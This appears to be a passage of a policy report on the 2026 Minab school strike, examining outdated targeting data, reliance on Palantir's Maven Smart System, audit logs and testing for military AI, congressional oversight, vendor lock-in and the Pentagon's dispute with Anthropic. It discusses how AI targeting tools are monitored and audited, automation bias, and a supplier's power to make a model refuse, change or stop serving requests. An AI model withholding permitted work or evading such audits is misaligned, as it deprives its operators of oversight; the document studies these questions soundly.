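The Airwars minimum is the best-supported figure because its researchers identified every person in it by name. The prosecutor's count is also credible because he lowered an official toll of 168 that Iran had already turned into a symbol. Iran's footballers wore the number 168 on their jackets at the World Cup. The 182 figure may come from a report that mistook the early total for the number of children. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the UN mission's toll as at least 156, one fewer than EconoTimes does.

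### A record that nobody corrected

The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to a summary of a 7 July CNN report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that images from 2017 show an outdoor play area. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), citing Bloomberg's September investigation, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In December 2025, less than three months before the strike, a satellite photographed what appeared to be many people playing in the yard.

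Satellites had therefore collected the evidence that staff needed. In 2019, at least one analyst noticed the changes while studying possible targets and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which US staff choose targets, according to Bloomberg's June report, as summarised by Шафирко (2026) in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*.

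The note's contents are less clear. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but the accounts of Bloomberg's reporting mention only that the analyst had noticed changes. A note about a new wall would have given a later reader much less reason to remove the target than a note that the building was a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database. This is probably the same episode. None of these accounts names the tool or its developer.

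The official record therefore still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Just Security, drawing on news reports about the military's preliminary inquiry, attributes the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency. CENTCOM then used the outdated information to create the strike coordinates.

### The checks before an attack

A base is a deliberate target, meaning that staff select it in advance, unlike a launcher that might move within half an hour. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how staff normally check such targets. CENTCOM maintains a list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software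 to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike. A reviewer who saw only an outdated label and a recent picture might not have noticed anything odd.

Staff could have corrected the record at any time in the previous seven years, so the pace of the first day doesn't fully explain the error. They ran short of time only in the last stage before the war. According to Xinhua's account of the CNN report, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly during that stage and for weeks after the war began. Analysts first updated the "high-level" targets, which were mobile ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, that posed the most immediate danger to US forces. They did not get to many of the "low-level" targets, including the one in Minab.

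That order was reasonable, since a launcher's position can go out of date in minutes. But it left a large risk among the fixed sites, because a building's use can change while its location stays the same. Staff who considered only a target's location would have thought the school was one of the safest entries on the list.

Specialists in protecting civilians might have caught this, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's investigation. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. If an internet search and a look at a recent image took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about two working days for a team of ten and four weeks for one person. An internet search might have been enough to identify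 the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

Part of the problem predated the cuts. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that people at the Pentagon knew while he worked there that its no-strike list, which records protected sites such as schools and hospitals, was out of date. His office was updating the list until Hegseth reduced the office's size. A fully staffed office might still have missed the mistake at Minab, but the cuts removed people whose job was to look for such mistakes.

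### Three explanations

Early speculation focused on Anthropic's Claude. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot had apparently not been decisive in choosing the target. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), people familiar with the targeting said in March that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. Three later lines of reporting differ on how much people and software each contributed.

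| Account | Basis | Main explanation | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Staff missed changes in the images and public information about the school | Little, because the site was probably already on a pre-war list |
| Bloomberg, June and September | People familiar with or involved in the Pentagon's review | An analyst's note in an unlinked tool, outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven | MSS recommended the site and did not flag the old intelligence |
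| CNN, July | Three people familiar with the decisions | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date | Databases contained the warnings |

Albergotti argues in Semafor that people made an error that AI would probably have avoided. His account of the target list is persuasive, and later reports support it. But his sources mostly described what would normally happen, so they are weaker evidence of what CENTCOM did in February. He is probably right that software could have spotted the new wall, but only if someone had run it on this site.

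His headline also sets up a false choice, because relying too much on a machine is a human error. Erfan's headline misleads in the opposite direction. The Pentagon has published no findings that blame AI, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described reliance on it as one of several failures.

The clearest apparent conflict between the reports is about warnings. Bloomberg's sources said some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. CNN's sources said commanders had received warnings and bypassed them for "expediency". If both accounts are about warnings from Maven, one must be wrong.

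### Was the "target-development platform" MSS?

In Cohen's article, CNN describes the warnings as being in "critical databases", and Libnanews (2026) uses the same words in its summary of the original CNN report. Xinhua names two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Both hold the military's information on targets, and neither is MSS. The New Arab instead placed the warnings in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", a phrase that could easily describe MSS.

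The warnings were therefore most likely in the official databases, although only Xinhua among these outlets names the databases. If so, the databases marked the information as needing an update before use, MSS raised no separate alarm, and the CNN and Bloomberg reports agree.

This leaves open what an MSS user could see. Suppose a database entry has three parts: a position, the label "IRGC facility" and an instruction to recheck the site before use. If engineers had connected only the position and the label to MSS, the target would have looked ready to attack. If they had also connected the instruction, but designers had put it behind a menu, a hurried officer could have missed it. If the instruction was plainly visible on the screen, the officer must have ignored it. The school would have ended up on the strike list in each case, but a different person would have been at fault.

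Common Dreams' account of the CNN report says senior officials received messages telling them the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, at least some commanders knew of the problem regardless of what MSS displayed. They may have known only that many records were old, without knowing that one described a school. Even that would have been a good reason to delay strikes on unverified buildings, especially those that posed no immediate danger to US forces.

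### What MSS may have added

EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that MSS included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Pentagon officials say the system does not independently select targets. Both statements could be true if MSS took the site from the existing list and ranked it, and a person then approved it.

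The recommendation could still have done harm by appearing to confirm the official database independently. If MSS took the label from that database, an officer who became more confident after seeing the site in both was counting one source twice. Staff who expected MSS to flag old intelligence would also have been prone to overlook it when no warning appeared, which is an omission error caused by automation bias.

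MSS also made the pace possible. Bloomberg's sources said it had cut hours of work on proposed target lists to minutes. With slower tools, CENTCOM might have struck fewer sites on the first day and left out a low-priority site like this one. But commanders could have used some of the time saved to check old records.

### Palantir's answer and the new checks

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Erfan. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Its claim about the data is strong, since the company did not classify the site and could not have corrected the military's record by itself. The claim about deficiencies is harder to assess without the contract, which might have required MSS to warn users about old or conflicting data.

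After the strike, Palantir added functions to MSS that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan thinks this fixes the gap that contributed to the strike. The new functions suggest that such checks were technically possible, but adding them does not mean Palantir admitted fault, and the Pentagon may never have asked for them before. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch. If there is another such strike, Palantir will find it harder to argue that identifying deficiencies is someone else's job.

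The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to MSS, which can now help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM has added more open-source intelligence to its targeting work, which could include the kind of business listing that mentioned the school. It has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

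These are sensible changes, and the last may matter most because it does not depend on software detecting the error. But MSS still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building as a clinic and an analyst removes it from that day's list, another command could still find the old label a year later and plan an attack, unless someone also changes the official record. The analyst's 2019 note failed in much the same way, because the correction stayed in a system that other staff did not consult.

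No error rates for the new checks are public. If five of 1,000 planned targets were really civilian sites and the software caught four, it would prevent four mistaken strikes, but reviewers might check the fifth less carefully than before because the software had not flagged it. CENTCOM could test for this by putting known civilian sites into practice target lists.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon has described the officer in charge of the investigation as a general from outside CENTCOM but has not given a name. Lawmakers say this officer submitted a first version of the report in April. CENTCOM has held the report since then. A US official told Cohen that it needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

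By early July, the DIA had not started the third stage of the damage assessment, in which its analysts examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. They usually do this after an important strike, and Cohen's sources called its absence unprecedented for a strike of this importance. The US official said that the independent investigation had replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One source disagreed and said that Pentagon leaders were in "damage control". In 2025 a DIA review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. That history makes the source's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

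The secrecy also made it harder for the US military to learn from the strike. CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what service members had told the investigators, even though US commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. CENTCOM evidently learned some lessons, since it later changed its software and procedures.

By October the report had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The Pentagon appears not to have released it since. By comparison, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the department accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. The greater complexity of the Minab case does not explain why officials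 would withhold a nearly finished report until after an election.

The UN mission published its findings on 14 September. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. In the school strike, the suspected crime was "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. But the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to argue that the mission favours Tehran.

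According to YAC News, the mission concluded that a Tomahawk had been aimed at the school. The leaked accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry also suggest that the missiles hit the targets planners had chosen. The error was therefore in the choice of target, not the weapon's guidance.

### Which failures were whose

The state was responsible for most of the known failures. Its agencies kept an outdated record and did not act on an analyst's correction, its leaders cut the staff who might have caught the mistake, and its commanders approved the attack. An army that wrote all its own software could have failed in the same way. The case is poor evidence that a private firm's classification misled the military, because the wrong label came from the military's own records.

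If Bloomberg's sources are right, MSS can be criticised more narrowly for recommending a site without flagging that its record was years out of date. Software can easily check how old a record is. For example, it could hold back every fixed target that nobody had verified in the past year until a named officer checked it or accepted the risk. Such a rule would have been far simpler than teaching a model to recognise a playground. But it might also have held up hundreds of legitimate targets, so commanders would have needed the staff to clear them and the patience to wait.

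No one can yet say who was responsible for the missing safeguard. Palantir may have failed to build it, the Pentagon may not have asked for it, or engineers may never have connected the dates and warnings to MSS. It is also unclear where CENTCOM personnel got the idea that MSS would flag old intelligence. They may have heard this in training or a sales demonstration, or assumed it because the system had worked well before. The contract, the training material and the system's logs from late February would probably answer these questions, and investigators should be able to obtain all three.

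The strike shows how people can delegate a task by accident. Some staff relied on MSS to detect bad intelligence, but the company that built it says this was not its responsibility. A written agreement on who had to verify the age of each record, and what MSS would do if nobody had, might have exposed this misunderstanding before the war.

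## Who can inspect the system

To find out what CENTCOM's staff saw before the Minab strike, an investigator would need more than the finished target list. The list might show that MSS recommended the site, but not which version of the record MSS used, which warnings it displayed or who closed them. In Small Wars Journal, Makonnen calls the ability to see a system's results "operational visibility" and the ability to see how it produced them "process visibility".

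### Reconstructing one recommendation

Suppose an inspector wants to know, months later, why the platform ranked the launcher in the desert fortieth. These records would help:

| Record | What it would tell the inspector |
|---|---|
| Data version | Which images, signals and reports the platform held at the time, and how old they were |
| Model version | Which detector examined the image, and which language model answered any questions |
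| Threshold | Whether the detection passed, and by how much |
| Ontology version | What "launcher" and "threat" meant that day |
| Ranking weights | Why 39 other targets came first |
| User actions | Who opened the entry, what they changed and how long they spent on it |
| Alerts dismissed | Which warnings appeared, and who closed them |

An inspector needs to know which settings were in use at the time, because engineers keep changing them. Suppose the model gave a second launcher a score of 0.58 on a night when the threshold was 0.6, so no box appeared. A week later engineers lowered the threshold to 0.55. An inspector who reruns the image under the new setting will see a box and may blame the analyst for ignoring it. If the detector, threshold, ontology and weights have each had four versions, there are 256 possible combinations. A dated record of every change would let the inspector find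 the one in use that night, and would be easy to keep.

Language models are harder to check because the same question can produce different answers, so an inspector would need a record of the original question, the database search and the answer. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Claude, which MSS then used, drafted legal justifications for strikes. If so, an inspector would also need those drafts and any changes a lawyer made.

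A log also has to show what was on the screen, because a warning in the database may have been hidden behind a menu.

Even a complete log does not show how a model produced its output. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reaches a decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That is too pessimistic about a ranking that adds up weighted scores, which anyone with the weights could check, but it is fair for a large neural network. An inspector could still test whether an input mattered by changing it and rerunning the saved case. If removing a single radar report moved the launcher from fortieth to third, that report affected the ranking, even if nobody could say how the model had used it.

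Public accounts of MSS mostly describe what users can do with it and contain little about what it records. Users confirm or reject the models' labels, so the software must register those choices at least briefly. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published a list of what the system logs. A military spokesperson told Airwars that there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had relied on AI. The spokesperson may have meant that MSS keeps no such record, or that nobody has linked its logs to the records of strikes.

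### Is one platform easier to audit?

Makonnen accepts that a platform's logs could make decisions easier to reconstruct. Before MSS, staff worked across eight or nine systems, so records were scattered. If each of nine systems kept a usable record of its part 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, an investigator would find a complete trail only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), compared with 90% for a single platform with the same reliability. The investigator could also rerun part of the platform's process, but could not rerun a staff meeting.

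But when a shared log fails, all the records are lost at once, whereas separate systems usually leave some evidence. Separate records can also contradict each other, which helps expose anyone who has altered one. The government could reduce the risks of lost records and undetected changes by keeping its own copy of the log, which neither the vendor nor the unit under investigation could edit.

A platform's log also covers only what happens on the platform. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 recorded them in a separate tool, so even a complete MSS log would not have contained the note. The argument for a single platform is still strong for decisions that staff make inside it, provided that it keeps good logs and inspectors can read them.

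### The Army's "black box" memo

The best public evidence that internal processes can be hard to see concerns a different system, the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising NGC2, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo.

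"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and no log tracked what they did. The system also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed assessment. Chiulli also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", ExecutiveGov reported.

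The memo attributed these problems to the system's "black box" nature, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. "Black box" usually refers to models whose reasoning nobody can follow, but Chiulli complained about ordinary security. Engineers have known for decades how to restrict access and log users' actions.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Both statements may be true, since Palantir's own software could be secure while the wider system lacked logs and access controls. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, supported the companies, describing the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing security flaws, and the Army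 said it had "mitigated" the problems immediately. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering a provision to withhold half of NGC2's development money until it had evidence that the system worked.

By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command has tested the system's defences, and in one recent trial the monitoring software automatically quarantined an application that was behaving oddly. These steps address Chiulli's worries about outside code. The officials Axios quotes did not say whether the Army could now see what each user had opened or changed, which would matter more in investigating a bad strike. *III Armored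 Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army began giving the system to III Armored Corps in September, after two divisions had experimented with it for more than a year.

Encouragingly, an Army official had enough access to find the flaws within months of the contract award, and enough independence to describe them bluntly in a memo. But the public learned of them only because reporters saw the memo.

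### Inspectors inside the Pentagon

MSS users can check individual detections, but they may lack the time or clearance to find out how the software set a threshold or ranking. Makonnen argues that a promise of human oversight should specify who reviews the output, who may override it and how staff record their disagreement. Without a record of disagreement, an inspector who found 1,000 approvals could not tell whether anyone had objected.

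The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, which was the CDAO until September, is in a better position to ask for the vendor's documents because it runs the programme, but it may not have people who can judge them. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies. The unit had asked contractors to explain on worksheets how their products met the department's AI principles. Contractors often left out sensitive information or basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review found that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. Toh and Ayoub do not say whether Palantir was among those vendors, and the department may have hired more specialists since.

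The Pentagon has also relied on Scale AI to develop a framework for testing language models, although the company sells the Pentagon military products built on such models. A supplier knows a lot about how these models fail, so its help is valuable. But it has a reason to prefer tests that its own products pass, so someone else should choose the final test cases.

That could be a job for the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether major weapons systems work in realistic conditions. In 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth halved its staff and ended all its contractor support. The office oversees 268 systems, according to Toh and Ayoub, who don't say whether MSS is one of them. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.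 These cuts are especially damaging for software that changes often, because testers can't assume that earlier results still apply.

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste and misconduct and can examine how officials ran a programme. A 2022 audit of the Army's augmented-reality headset found that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and a congressman revealed that year that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from using the headset. In a similar audit of MSS, the inspector general could check whether anyone had set an acceptable error rate before commanders used it in a war. Auditors could do this without technical help, though they would need it to judge whether the rate was sensible.

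### Congress, allies and the public

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can compare programmes across the department, but some contracts make this difficult. Toh and Ayoub report that about half of the Pentagon's "other transactions", flexible agreements often used for prototypes, go to groups of companies that bid together. GAO concluded that this makes it harder for Congress and taxpayers to learn which groups receive awards and how much the department invests in each technology. Auditors will also struggle to find out how a component works if they can't identify the company that built it.

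Members of Congress can ask about a particular strike. Within two weeks of the attack on the school in Minab, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats had sent the Pentagon letters. The House members asked whether staff had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. With a good log, Pentagon staff could probably answer both questions within hours. On 24 March Air Force Times reported that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation, and the Pentagon has still not published its inquiry.

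These letters came from the minority party and can't force the Pentagon to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party usually decides whether it does. Toh and Ayoub add that Congress often lacks the expertise to examine military technology, partly because it eliminated its Office of Technology Assessment. Lawmakers can learn from classified briefings what a system did, but without technical staff they may not know to ask which threshold it used.

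The obstacles to inspection for an allied government depend on whether it is buying the platform or supporting a partner that uses one. A buyer such as Poland may want to inspect software that a foreign company regards as a trade secret and that may draw on US intelligence Poland is not cleared to see. A government that aids a partner can count the weapons it sends, but Makonnen points out that this does not show how a private platform influenced what the partner's officers regarded as a threat. The partner may also have good reasons to keep its targeting records secret during a war.

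Procurement records sometimes let the public see what the military spends on these systems. Toh and Ayoub used them to find that the Pentagon had committed $293 million under its main MSS contract, less than a quarter of the ceiling. But the records seldom show whether a product met its specifications, and freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and commercial information. Procurement databases omit classified contracts, and in 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon also removed some surveillance and intelligence-sharing contracts from them. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the use of opaque AI inside secret national security work a "double black box", and Toh and Ayoub say proprietary software makes it a triple one.

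### Does Directive 3000.09 cover MSS?

The Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI probably does not cover most of what MSS does. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets rules for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further operator action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A platform that ranks targets and leaves the attack to an aircrew is a decision-support system. The boundary would be harder to draw if MSS began to run the targeting itself.

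Even for weapons, the directive's strictest safeguard may rarely have been used. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed such a review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees in Congress when it waives the directive.

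National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in 2024, came closer to covering MSS. Toh and Ayoub think it applied to AI that identifies targets. The memorandum required testing and risk assessments for high-impact uses, though officials could waive these requirements and the list of such uses was secret. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026.

His replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It set the same deadline for a government policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

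The new memorandum also says that no company should be able to "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help with unannounced software updates that might change a target ranking, but how much it helps depends on whether small edits count as material. In the earlier ranking example, changing the weight on importance from 0.55 to 0.5 was enough to move a launcher above a headquarters.

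Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision would weaken the existing safeguards. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents caused by AI targeting recommendations, and which civilian-harm staff were working on decision-support systems. He requested answers by 26 June.

### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee wanted to remove the uncertainty about decision support. Its draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The wording includes target development and the choice of weapons, so it would plainly cover MSS. Clark called this a "big change". A committee section list also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and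 vulnerabilities.

The Senate committee's draft was more specific about evidence. Liang reports that it would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", give operators enough information to monitor them, and allow people to intervene. It would also create a store of data on failures and near misses, and have the operational testing office check how systems perform against adversaries who adapt. The data on near misses would be especially useful because they can reveal the same software errors as fatal strikes but may not prompt an investigation, as when an analyst removes a school from a target list an hour before a strike.

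The drafts would work best together, because the House wording clearly covers recommendations and the Senate wording specifies what the Pentagon must keep. They may not survive in that form. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated bill, which both chambers still had to pass. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Public reports would help outsiders, but the office would still need enough staff to do the tests.

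The previous year's defence act had already required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to LawAI. But a model that passes can still give a bad recommendation if it uses an outdated record, so an assessment of MSS would have to include the data and the display.

### What each remedy would reveal

| Remedy | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
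| Audit logs | What the platform held, what the officer saw and what the officer did | Whether the recommendation was right |
| Independent testing | How often the system fails on cases with known answers | Failures in conditions that the testers did not try |
| Contract rights to inspect | Thresholds, definitions, model documents and code | How staff use the system under pressure |
| Oversight scaled to influence on targeting | Nothing by itself, but it directs inspectors to the riskiest functions | Functions whose influence officials underestimate |

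Inspectors need both logs and tests, as an experimental Air Force system shows. In 2021 the system was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence in its answers. Toh and Ayoub explain that it had received sensor footage from an angle unlike the one in its training data. A log would have recorded 90% confidence beside each wrong answer, so only a test with known answers could expose the mistake. But if the system had contributed to a bad strike, an investigator would have needed a log to learn what the officer saw.

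Tests also need enough cases. If inspectors put 100 outdated records of schools into a practice target list and the software flags them all, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, because a system that misses 3% of such records would pass this test about one time in 20. Inspectors would have to repeat the test after any important update, and the testing office may no longer have the staff to do that.

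Toh and Ayoub recommend that the Pentagon use its existing contracting powers to obtain enough access to vendors' data for real audits. To protect trade secrets, government staff with the right clearances could examine the ranking formula under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it matched the commander's instructions. The Pentagon would have more leverage if it negotiated this access before signing a contract. Examining the internals would be less useful for a large neural network, because even an expert can learn little from its weights. Inspectors would learn more by running their own cases through it.

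Makonnen's proposal to match oversight to a system's influence on targeting would save inspectors' time, but it is hard to apply to MSS as a whole. The same platform holds supply records and target lists, and most of its users may never propose an attack, so the Pentagon would have to grade individual functions. A map of spare parts might need a yearly check, while the target ranking would need full logs and a new test whenever someone changed the formula. Grades would also have to change with use. If an analyst uses data on enemy fuel truck movements, collected for a supply study, to predict where launchers will appear, that data becomes part of targeting and needs the stricter checks.

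## Dependence on suppliers

A government can most easily insist on inspection rights or a lower price while it can still buy from someone else. Switching suppliers gets harder the longer its staff use a platform. Vendor lock-in is the point at which switching would take so much time or money, or lose so much capability, that the customer stays even if it is unhappy.

### How lock-in builds

Lock-in usually starts with the data. Once engineers have converted hundreds of feeds to suit one platform, a rival needs both a copy of the records and the links between them, such as a link between yesterday's radar track and this morning's launcher. Those links may depend on categories that the first vendor owns.

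Staff then learn the interface. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes a standard eight-hour course for operators. If all 100,000 Maven Smart System users took a similar course on a new platform, the training would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work. Many users would not need the whole course, but targeting staff would need far longer to regain their speed.

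Commands also rebuild their routines around the platform. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps has mandated a new app for situation reports that runs inside MSS, so a rival would have to replace the app as well as the map. The separate systems that staff used before MSS are disappearing. Stanley said in September 2026 that new software could take 18 months to get from a public call for proposals to permission to run on military networks, according to Defense One. His office is trying to shorten this, but for now a commander who wanted to leave MSS might no longer have the old tools and could wait months for new ones.

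Switching costs let a supplier charge more. If changing platform would cost S and the customer plans T years ahead, the supplier can charge up to S/T a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the customer money. With a switching cost of $600 million and a five-year horizon, that maximum premium is $120 million a year. If the customer then builds an app on the platform that would cost $50 million to rebuild elsewhere, the premium can rise to $130 million a year. The real switching cost of MSS is not public.

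Officials have good reason to take these steps, because each makes the platform more useful. The government would also be locked in to a platform it built itself, but it would not have to negotiate the price or terms of use with an outside company.

### Withdrawing, restricting and changing a service

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list ways in which a supplier can influence military decisions without any formal authority over them. Three concern what the supplier can do to the service:

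| Supplier's power | What might happen to an officer asking about launchers | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it | The assistant stops working | A tested replacement |
| Restrict it | The assistant refuses some questions, or the contract forbids them | Terms agreed before the command depends on it |
| Change it | An update makes the same question produce a different list | The right to keep or restore an older version |

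Wei and Shu describe two further problems that can arise without bad intent: a customer may be unable to find out why a model refused a request, and staff may gradually adapt their expectations to what one supplier's product can do.

How easily a supplier can use these powers depends on where the software runs. A company can switch off a service in its own data centre within minutes. It has much less control over a model installed on a closed military network, although the customer will eventually want a newer version. The supplier's government can also cut off the customer, as the United States did when it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images.

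### The Anthropic dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length.

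In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. CSIS notes that for Anthropic this meant removing restrictions the Pentagon had previously accepted. Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on the 26th.

The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth then said that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

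The Pentagon's main argument, in an official statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), was that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also worried that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Press reports in the court record connect the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

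Amodei replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making". Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company also said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

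The two positions differ because the law permits some things that Anthropic's terms did not. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review. As for surveillance, Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers. An agency might think it lawful to search such data for Americans' movements with a language model, while Anthropic might regard the search as mass surveillance. Toh and Ayoub think such large-scale analysis conflicts with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but an "any lawful use" clause would leave that judgement to the government.

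The Pentagon has a strong case that elected officials, who answer to voters and courts, should decide how the military uses its tools. That is a reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it doesn't by itself justify telling unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

### Two laws and two rulings

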